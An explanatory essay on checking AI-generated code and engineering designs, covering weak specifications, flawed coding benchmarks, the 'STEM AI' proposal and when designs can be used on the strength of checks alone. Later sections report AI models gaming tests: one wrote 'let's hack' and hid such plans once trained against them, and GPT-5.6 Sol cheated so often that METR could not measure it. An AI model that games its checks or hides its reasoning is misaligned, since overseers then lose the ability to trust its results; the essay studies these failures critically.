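These were models from 2025, and success rates have risen since. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that a new verification method raised the score at small computing budgets from 15% to 55% on Verina, a set of Lean tasks that the vericoding benchmark also draws on. *Vero* (2026) sets harder tasks, in which an agent must build a whole verified code repository. It gives credit only if the agent proves every specification, because an agent could otherwise collect points for the easy ones, and a missing proof may mean the code is wrong. Results are hard to compare over time because the field has no standard benchmark for Lean or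 Verus, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes.

A high score shows that models can satisfy the specifications they receive, which is verification. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a random sample of successful results by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that were badly translated from another language. Nearly a quarter of the sampled proofs were therefore valid but proved something other than what the original task required. When a specification was weak, the models often gave a trivial solution.

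A program can be called "verified" even if nothing has been proved about its answers. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another group's method for generating Python programs via Dafny. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran it ten times on each of 164 short problems, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things such as whether the program would eventually stop, but not whether its answer was right. The original method checks answers by running examples, so Vempaty and colleagues criticise how people report the acceptance rate, not the method itself.

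Their own system requires each proof to refer to a separately written specification. On one set of contest problems, it produced 1,545 fully verified Rust programs, of which 229 (15%) failed hidden tests. On another set, 11% failed. Weak specifications are one possible cause, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also explain the failures.

### Testing a specification

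Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent formalization" for translating what a user wants into specifications that a computer can check. He argues that the main difficulty is validating the specifications, because only the user can ultimately say whether they are right. Engineers can still measure some of a specification's faults by using examples of correct answers.

A specification is sound if it accepts correct answers, and complete if it rejects wrong ones. To estimate completeness, engineers take a correct answer, alter it in various ways, and count how many of the altered answers the specification rejects. They don't need a program to do this. For the sorting example, take the input [3, 1, 2], with the correct answer [1, 2, 3]:

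| Altered answer | "In order" | "In order" and "each number equally often" |
|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | Rejected | Rejected |
| [1, 2] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [ ] | Accepted | Rejected |
| [1, 2, 4] | Accepted | Rejected |

Both specifications accept the correct answer, but the first catches only one of the four errors. Lahiri used a method like this to find the flaw in the "strong" specification for common elements. The score depends on which alterations the engineers choose. If every alteration had only shuffled the list, the faulty sorting specification would have scored 100%. Lahiri points out that the alterations should resemble mistakes people and AI systems really make.

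Vempaty and colleagues applied a related check, one of a set of four, to 1,316 programs that already had a proof and had passed their tests. Only 535 (41%) passed all four checks. Given the proofs and the passed tests, most of the failures were presumably due to the specifications.

Engineers can also alter the program instead of its answers. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, either the disabled piece didn't matter or the specification is incomplete, and a person has to decide which. The search can also be slow. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts on one function to rediscover IronFleet's missing requirement, but about 8,000 on another.

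Both methods assume that someone knows the correct answers. A user who asks a program to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could want [1, 2, 3, 4], or could want every repeated number removed entirely, leaving [1, 3, 4]. The TiCoder system generates several programs and looks for inputs for which they produce different outputs. It shows the user a proposed result for such an input, and the user answers yes, no or undefined. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated programs they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

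That is a large improvement from a few questions, though the study was small and used short benchmark problems. To answer the questions, users need to know what they want, but not how any of the programs work or what a postcondition is. The method's weakness is that it depends on the candidate programs disagreeing. If every candidate for the infusion pump's alarm monitored only the pressure, none would sound the alarm when the tube slipped off the needle, so TiCoder would not generate a question about that case.

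### Human review of acceptance criteria

Many teams write their specifications in ordinary language as acceptance criteria, the conditions for deciding whether a product does what a user asked for. For example, a banking app must show the new balance after a payment. Language models can draft these criteria in seconds. Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering*, argue that human review must then be an explicit part of validation rather than an informal cleanup afterwards.

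In their prototype, up to four models draft criteria for the same request. A reviewer compares the drafts side by side, selects or edits criteria or asks for new ones, and submits a final version. The system treats nothing as final until then, and it records the reviewer's choices. They keep a person in this role because a fluent criterion may rest on an assumption nobody made or leave out something important. To notice this, the reviewer has to know the project and what the people affected by it want. Reviewers have reason to look more closely where the drafts differ, because the request itself may be ambiguous there.

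This is a good argument that people have information the models lack, but it doesn't show that reviewers use it well. Abbasi and colleagues haven't measured any gain in correctness. They also say that a reviewer's final submission doesn't establish that the criteria are right or that everyone affected agrees with them. In their illustration, the final version contains two similar criteria about updating the balance. A reviewer who faces 200 plausible criteria may approve most of them unread. Showing reviewers where drafts or programs disagree, as TiCoder does, would probably make better use of their time.

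### Tests as specifications

Most machine-written code comes with no proof, so in practice a set of tests serves as its specification. For example, in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, a model proposes a patch (a change to the code) and succeeds if the patch passes the project's tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which patches a project accepts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by five models and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR scaled the models' acceptance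 rates against that baseline, which turned a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke something else, so anyone should reject them. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. How much those faults matter depends on who will read the code. A maintainer who expects to repair it next year has good reason to insist on clarity, while a firm that plans to have a model rewrite it each time may not care.

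The figure may be lower for current models, since the newest in the study dates from September 2025. The models also had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their patches after comments. In an earlier, similar comparison, METR tested one model on 18 much larger tasks, but its own staff did the reviewing. The newer study is more convincing because its reviewers were maintainers who didn't know where the patches came from.

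Tests can also reject correct code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, once estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder, at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flaws in the 362 tasks outside the audit. METR had found only one issue out of 27 where the tests rejected a patch that a maintainer would have accepted. The two results aren't directly comparable, because METR counted good patches that actually failed and OpenAI counted tests that could fail a good patch.

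OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, which makes them unsound in Lahiri's sense. Others cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. In other tasks, the instructions leave out a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. Part of the problem, according to OpenAI, is that developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to describe every acceptable solution.

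AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249. The engineers named inadequate tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The agents may be worse at noticing what is missing, or the engineers may have been stricter.

### When the specification is as hard as the program

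A specification is useful to a human reader mainly if it is easier to understand than the program, and sometimes it isn't. Bursuc and colleagues mention benchmark specifications that repeat an implementation of the algorithm. Similarly, a payroll program might have to follow 200 pages of tax rules. A complete specification would have to include every rate, threshold and exception, so it could easily be as long as the code. A proof would show that the code matches the specification, but people would still have to check whether either matches the tax rules.

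Engineers can sometimes solve this by writing specifications in layers, with a short statement at the top and more detailed descriptions below, and proving that each layer satisfies the one above. People then have to read only the top layer. This suits systems like IronFleet, which has about 34,000 lines of code and proof, but whose main purpose fits in a sentence: the group of computers should behave like a single reliable one. But anything missing from the top layer can also be missing from every layer below, as the rule about duplicate requests shows. Layers also won't help much with payroll, because no short statement implies all the tax rates.

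A suitable notation can make even a long specification easier to check. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that translates published descriptions of network messages into specifications in a specialised language, from which another tool generates the code. 3DGen has handled 20 standard formats. An expert who knows a format can presumably compare the specification with the published description section by section, which would be much harder with the generated code.

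Another approach is to prove a few important properties separately, instead of seeking a complete specification that people can read. For the payroll program, these might be that net pay plus deductions always equals gross pay, and that two employees in identical circumstances always have the same deductions. A payroll clerk can understand both, and a proof can cover every possible employee. Lahiri reports that a single well-chosen property of a module's data can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

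But a program that deducts nothing from anybody satisfies both payroll properties, just as the empty list satisfied the sorting specification. The firm should therefore test its list of properties by putting errors into correct payslips and seeing which altered payslips still satisfy it. Payslips with the wrong tax rate would, so the firm could check the rates against worked examples from the tax office. The properties and examples together still wouldn't be a complete specification, so errors could go undetected in unusual cases that neither covers.

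People can also judge a difficult specification by its consequences. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. Anyone who has used a counter can see that this is wrong without reading either specification. Fonseca and colleagues recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such checks, which is sensible because an author who forgot about duplicate requests is unlikely to write a check for them.

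## Using designs from a restricted AI system on the strength of checks alone

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from doing harm, have proposed building systems that know a lot about engineering and as little as possible about people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls one version "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which examine what a model is computing, to make sure it isn't considering anything outside those subjects. It is check-only use if people accept the system's designs because they pass stated checks, not because anyone understands them.

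### Why leave people out

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the motive in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine asking a very capable AI system to design a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first try it on invented cities, some of them outlandish. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics.

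Whether the developers should be satisfied depends partly on what the system has learned about them. If it has learned what people approve of, its designs may be good at moving passengers, winning approval, or some mixture of the two. A system that has learned only about transit has not learned to win approval, so a reviewer's approval is better evidence that the design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with an exam, which shows how much students know if they have studied the subject, but mostly shows that they can pass exams if they have studied only past papers.

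They also worry about programming errors. A small fault could cause a system with a detailed model of human psychology to use that model to manipulate people, whereas a faulty puzzle-solver would probably do less harm.

The restriction makes deception harder but doesn't rule it out. Whenever reviewers reject a bad design and the developers adjust the system until its designs pass, the developers favour versions of the system whose faults the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers, because it acts only when one version replaces another. The overview adds that a model confined to technical subjects could still design another model that isn't. It also predicts that the most capable STEM systems would, in the limit, have goals that conflict with people's, unless their training prevents this.

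Restricting a system also has a drawback. Developers often make AI systems safer by having people watch and correct them, but a system can learn about people from those corrections.

It isn't clear how to build a capable system this way. Today's leading language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they don't qualify. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in a computer-generated world would teach a system much less about people. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, includes methods for removing knowledge from an existing model or copying knowledge of only one domain into a new model. It gives AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that is highly capable in a narrow domain and easy to control.

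### Verification and validation of AI systems

AI safety researchers borrowed the distinction between verification and validation from engineering. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) adapts Boehm's two questions to AI systems, though it puts the second under the heading "validity" rather than "validation".

According to Russell and colleagues, a proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. These assumptions and requirements are Jackson's D and R, and a system with such a proof can still do harm if either is wrong.

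Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner. If it is instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container, it will keep dumping the same dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. They say that nobody can prove a specification desirable, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which aims for AI systems that provably meet mathematical requirements, therefore covers only part of the problem.

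The *Singapore Consensus* defines validation as ensuring that both the specification and the final system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". This definition covers what aircraft engineers and device makers each mean by the term, but it doesn't explain what to do when the three groups' needs conflict. The paper uses "validity" differently, to mean how well a test measures what it is claimed to measure.

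These documents are mostly about validating the AI system itself. A firm that uses a restricted system to design a pump also has to validate the pump. Firms that rely on checks alone hope that good checks on the pump will make up for not knowing much about the system that designed it.

### Unwritten requirements

Human engineers satisfy many requirements that nobody has written down. An engineer who wants to make the infusion pump lighter won't give its handle a sharp edge, because she knows it could cut the nurses who carry it. An AI system built without information about people could give the handle a sharp edge unless a requirement forbids it. Whoever validates the system's design therefore has to catch everything the specification left out.

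Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 100 things about the pump matter to its users, and the specification covers 80. A human engineer gets 18 of the other 20 right without being told, and a trial with nurses has a 90% chance of exposing each remaining problem. The trial then has an 81% chance of exposing both of the engineer's mistakes. If the restricted system gets all 20 wrong, the trial has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of exposing them all.

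A real system would get some of the 20 right by luck, or because physics allows no alternative. But it might do worse than chance on others. If the program scores designs by weight, it can improve the score by removing any feature that adds weight and that no requirement protects, such as the rounded edge of a handle.

Kumar and Garrabrant recognise that someone has to turn a vague, useful task into a precise one that doesn't depend on knowledge of people, and they find it hard to see how to automate that step without modelling people. Bertrand Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls prompting an AI system a form of requirements engineering, which he considers one of the hardest parts of software engineering. It is harder still with a restricted system, which, unlike a general language model, can't guess what a vague prompt means.

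One partial solution is to give the AI engineering standards and handbooks, which contain many lessons about users, such as how hard an elderly patient can twist a cap. Knowing such facts is very different from knowing which arguments persuade a reviewer, and the AI could reasonably have the first kind of knowledge without the second if developers could keep them apart. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that this may be difficult, since even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who wrote them.

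A firm could also have a second, unrestricted AI system look for missing requirements. That system might be good at predicting what nurses want, but also at persuading the firm that the list of requirements is complete. The firm could limit the damage by using the system only to suggest requirements for people to accept or reject, since a bad suggestion is easier to discard than a bad design. But this precaution wouldn't help with requirements that the system left out, deliberately or accidentally.

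### Searching for designs that pass

A system can exploit a weak check without knowing anything about people, as the evolutionary program did when it produced a radio instead of the intended oscillator.

Passing a check is weaker evidence that a design is good when the system has tried many designs. Suppose a check passes every good design and 1% of bad ones. If a human engineer submits one design with an even chance of being good and it passes, it is 99% likely to be good. But suppose a program tries 10,000 designs and ten are good. All ten pass, but so do about 100 bad ones, so a design that passes has a 9% chance of being good.

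A second check would help a lot if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. It would let through about one of the 100 bad designs and all ten good ones, raising the chance that a design that passes is good to about 91%. But the program must not use the second check in its search. If the firm keeps sending failed designs back for another try, the check gradually becomes part of the search.

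Some automated systems go further and relax the check after repeated failures. *EngiAgent* (2026) describes a set of language models that solve engineering problems, one of which verifies whether a program faithfully represents the original problem. If the program keeps failing, the verifier is instructed to "adopt more lenient verification standards". This may keep it from endlessly rejecting programs over harmless simplifications, which it is also instructed to distinguish from critical errors. But designs that repeatedly fail then face an easier test, when repeated failure should usually make people more suspicious.

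Language models can also notice and exploit weaknesses in their tests. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a model that wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning while finding programs that passed tests without solving the problem. When its developer trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

A more recent case comes from METR (2026), which tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. From the results it estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol's detected rate of cheating, such as using loopholes in the rules, was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how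 METR treated those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

R&D World reports that METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

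This bears only indirectly on restricted systems, because Sol is a general language model and METR was measuring its ability, not deciding whether to use its code. The range also comes from cheating METR detected, so it doesn't show how often bad work gets past a careful examiner. METR had access to the model's reasoning, which a firm that examines only finished designs wouldn't have. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report. Still, the result shows that the same record of passes can support very different conclusions, depending on whether a pass means the model did the task or only that it satisfied the scoring program.

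### Can people check a powerful design?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Garrabrant worked, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that if an AI system's design were powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems, people couldn't check it before using it. He says an AI system more capable than people will consider possibilities they haven't thought of and use facts they don't know. Its designs also affect a world that people only partly understand, so they can't work out all the consequences by reading the designs.

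Checking is often easier than designing, as with school timetables and mathematical proofs, but only for properties someone has specified. The usual reply to Yudkowsky relies on this ease of checking, but he seems right to be concerned about consequences nobody has thought to specify.

Yudkowsky's argument is much weaker for modest products. People don't need to foresee every consequence of a new bicycle pump, because they have used similar ones for a long time and the worst consequences are limited. So relying on checks alone could be sensible for many products and still not work for the ones he has in mind.

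This limits what a restricted system could achieve. The 2020 overview says STEM AI might bring huge benefits through fields such as nanotechnology, but people have little experience to draw on in these fields. It adds that a system which mustn't think about people couldn't help researchers make other AI systems safe, since that work involves thinking about what people want. The technology the restricted system produced might make those other systems easier to build.

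### Making designs easy to check

Engineers can ask for a design that is easy to check, rather than taking whatever design performs best and then looking for a way to check it. Sally Johnson and Ricky Butler, two NASA engineers, proposed this for aircraft computers in *Design for Validation* (1991). They want engineers to consider from the start how they will show that a system is reliable. Much of that work is verification in the terminology used here.

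Their first example has two processors, with the second taking over if the first fails. The system may fail with a probability of at most two in a million during a ten-hour mission. No such system can detect every failure and switch successfully every time, so let C be the fraction of single failures it survives. If each processor has a one in 1,000 chance of failing during the mission, the probability that the system fails is roughly:

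0.001² + 2 × 0.001 × (1 − C)

The first term is the chance that both processors fail, and the second is the chance that one fails and the switch doesn't work. To meet the target, C must be at least 0.9995. Johnson and Butler estimate that engineers could show this by deliberately causing 20,000 faults, which would take two weeks at one a minute.

In their second example, five processors have to achieve a failure probability of one in a billion. C must exceed 0.9999982, and the engineers would need to test over a million faults, which would take almost 1.9 years of continuous testing. Johnson and Butler would instead choose a design for which they can prove that no single fault brings the system down. With that proof, C is 1 and the experiment is unnecessary.

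They accept that this sometimes means rejecting a better product. If a design performs exceptionally well but requires hundreds of separate measurements to predict its reliability, they would choose a less capable one that needs few. They also acknowledge that the requirements behind a proof may be incomplete.

Liming Zhu and Qinghua Lu applied a similar idea to AI in 2026, which they called "verifiability-first" engineering. In Zhu and colleagues' summary, engineers state and divide a problem so that automated checks can handle as much of it as possible. For example, instead of asking an AI system for a whole building, a firm could ask for a beam that must carry a stated load, then for the joint that holds it. The firm would then have to check that the pieces work together, which is the step where Mohammed's processors failed.

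The need for such methods is growing. In a thesis for a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, Nora Ammann (2026) says that AI agents can write software much faster than people can verify it, and she expects the same problem to reach other kinds of engineering soon. The programme aims to improve mathematical modelling and formal proof with the help of AI. *Toward an Engineering of Science* (2026) makes a related proposal to reorganise research so that checking a claim takes less work relative to producing one. Both would help people check more designs, but people would still have to decide what to check for.

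### When check-only use is defensible

Five conditions make it reasonable to use a design that nobody understands. Take two products from the same restricted AI system. One is a heat exchanger for an office, a metal block in which hot water from one circuit warms the water in another through a maze of strange-looking channels. The other is an implant that sits under a patient's skin and releases a drug for a year. (Both are invented, as are their numbers.)

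| Condition | Heat exchanger | Implant |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are complete | Nearly, after long experience with similar products | Unlikely, since the product is new |
| Someone has tested the environment assumptions | Feasible for water, pressure and temperature | Difficult, because bodies differ and change |
| The product has few interfaces | Four pipes and a mounting | Tissue, immune system, other drugs, movement |
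| People can reverse a trial | Yes, with two valves | Only partly, by surgery |
| The possible harm has a limit | Yes, with ordinary safety equipment | Not without changing the design |

The first condition is the hardest to establish, because people can't list requirements they have forgotten. The other conditions partly compensate, because if a trial is cheap, harmless and easy to stop, people can discover a missing requirement by using the product. Otherwise, they need a good reason to think the list of requirements is complete before they start.

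### The heat exchanger

The hot circuit carries 2 kg of water a second, which should cool from 80 °C to 50 °C. Changing the temperature of a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.18 kilojoules, so this water should lose heat at a rate of 2 × 4.18 × 30, or about 251 kilowatts. The other circuit carries 3 kg a second, which should warm from 20 °C to 40 °C. It should gain heat at a rate of 3 × 4.18 × 20, which is also about 251 kilowatts. An engineer can measure both flows and all four temperatures without knowing anything about the channels. If the measured heat loss and gain differ, either heat is escaping or a measurement is wrong.

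The engineer also measures how much pressure the water loses in the block, and tests the block well above its working pressure. All of these checks could still miss problems caused by dirty water. A program that scores designs by heat transferred per kilogram will tend to select very narrow channels, which work well with clean water in a laboratory. But the water in an old heating system contains rust and scale. A thin deposit that adds a fifth to the resistance to heat flow would reduce the heat transferred by a sixth at the same temperature difference, and a few flakes of rust could block a narrow channel completely.

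Somebody who maintains heating systems would think of this even if they couldn't explain the shape of the channels, and would ask for a test with dirty water and a way to clean the block. The firm could then install the new exchanger beside the old one for a winter, with valves to switch back. A relief valve limits the pressure if there is a blockage, and the most likely serious failure is a cold office. Under these conditions, nobody needs to know why the channels twist.

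The same block would need far more scrutiny in an aircraft, which couldn't switch back to the old one on final approach. In January 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power in both engines as it approached Heathrow and landed short of the runway. British investigators concluded that ice had formed in the fuel system, come loose and restricted the flow where the fuel entered a heat exchanger on each engine. The certification requirements hadn't covered this risk because nobody had recognised it. The exchanger's designers were human and knew how it worked, but a product with simple, well-understood physics can still depend on a false assumption about what flows into it.

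### The implant

The implant releases 1 mg of its drug a day for a year, so it starts with 365 mg. Laboratory staff can measure the release in warm salt water for that long and may find it steady. But the body often forms a layer of scar tissue around an implant, which could slow the release, and a fever could speed it up. Some patients will also fall on the implant, have scans, take other medicines or become pregnant. A human designer would know that a patient may want to stop the treatment, and that a surgeon has to be able to find the implant to remove it. The restricted system would need a written requirement for each of these.

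Suppose also that 20 mg at once is dangerous. If the casing cracks, the implant could release more than 18 times that amount. A surgeon can remove the implant but not the drug already in the blood. If none of the 300 patients in a trial had a cracked implant, the trial would show only, with 95% confidence, that cracks affect at most about 1% of patients. If doctors later gave the implant to 100,000 people, up to about 1,000 could have one that cracks.

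Regulators approved levetiracetam without knowing its mechanism, but its makers could start with small doses and stop if someone became ill, and each tablet contained a limited amount. The first volunteer to receive the implant would carry a year's supply. Anyone allowing that would first need a strong reason to believe the casing wouldn't release it all at once. Laboratory tests of an unfamiliar casing would provide only weak evidence, because nobody would know which stresses to test.

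The firm could make the implant safer by limiting it to 15 mg, so that even a complete release would stay below the dangerous dose. But patients would then need a new implant every 15 days, which defeats much of its purpose.

A better option is to separate the part nobody understands from the part that limits the harm. The AI system could design the porous material that keeps the release steady, while engineers put the drug in a conventional sealed casing with a simple valve that lets through at most 2 mg a day. This resembles the simple backup at Sizewell B. If the porous material crumbles, the patient gets at most twice the intended dose, or perhaps none. Engineers would have to understand the casing and valve thoroughly, including how they could fail together. Doctors would have to decide whether patients could tolerate 2 mg a day, or several days without the drug, until someone noticed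 the fault.
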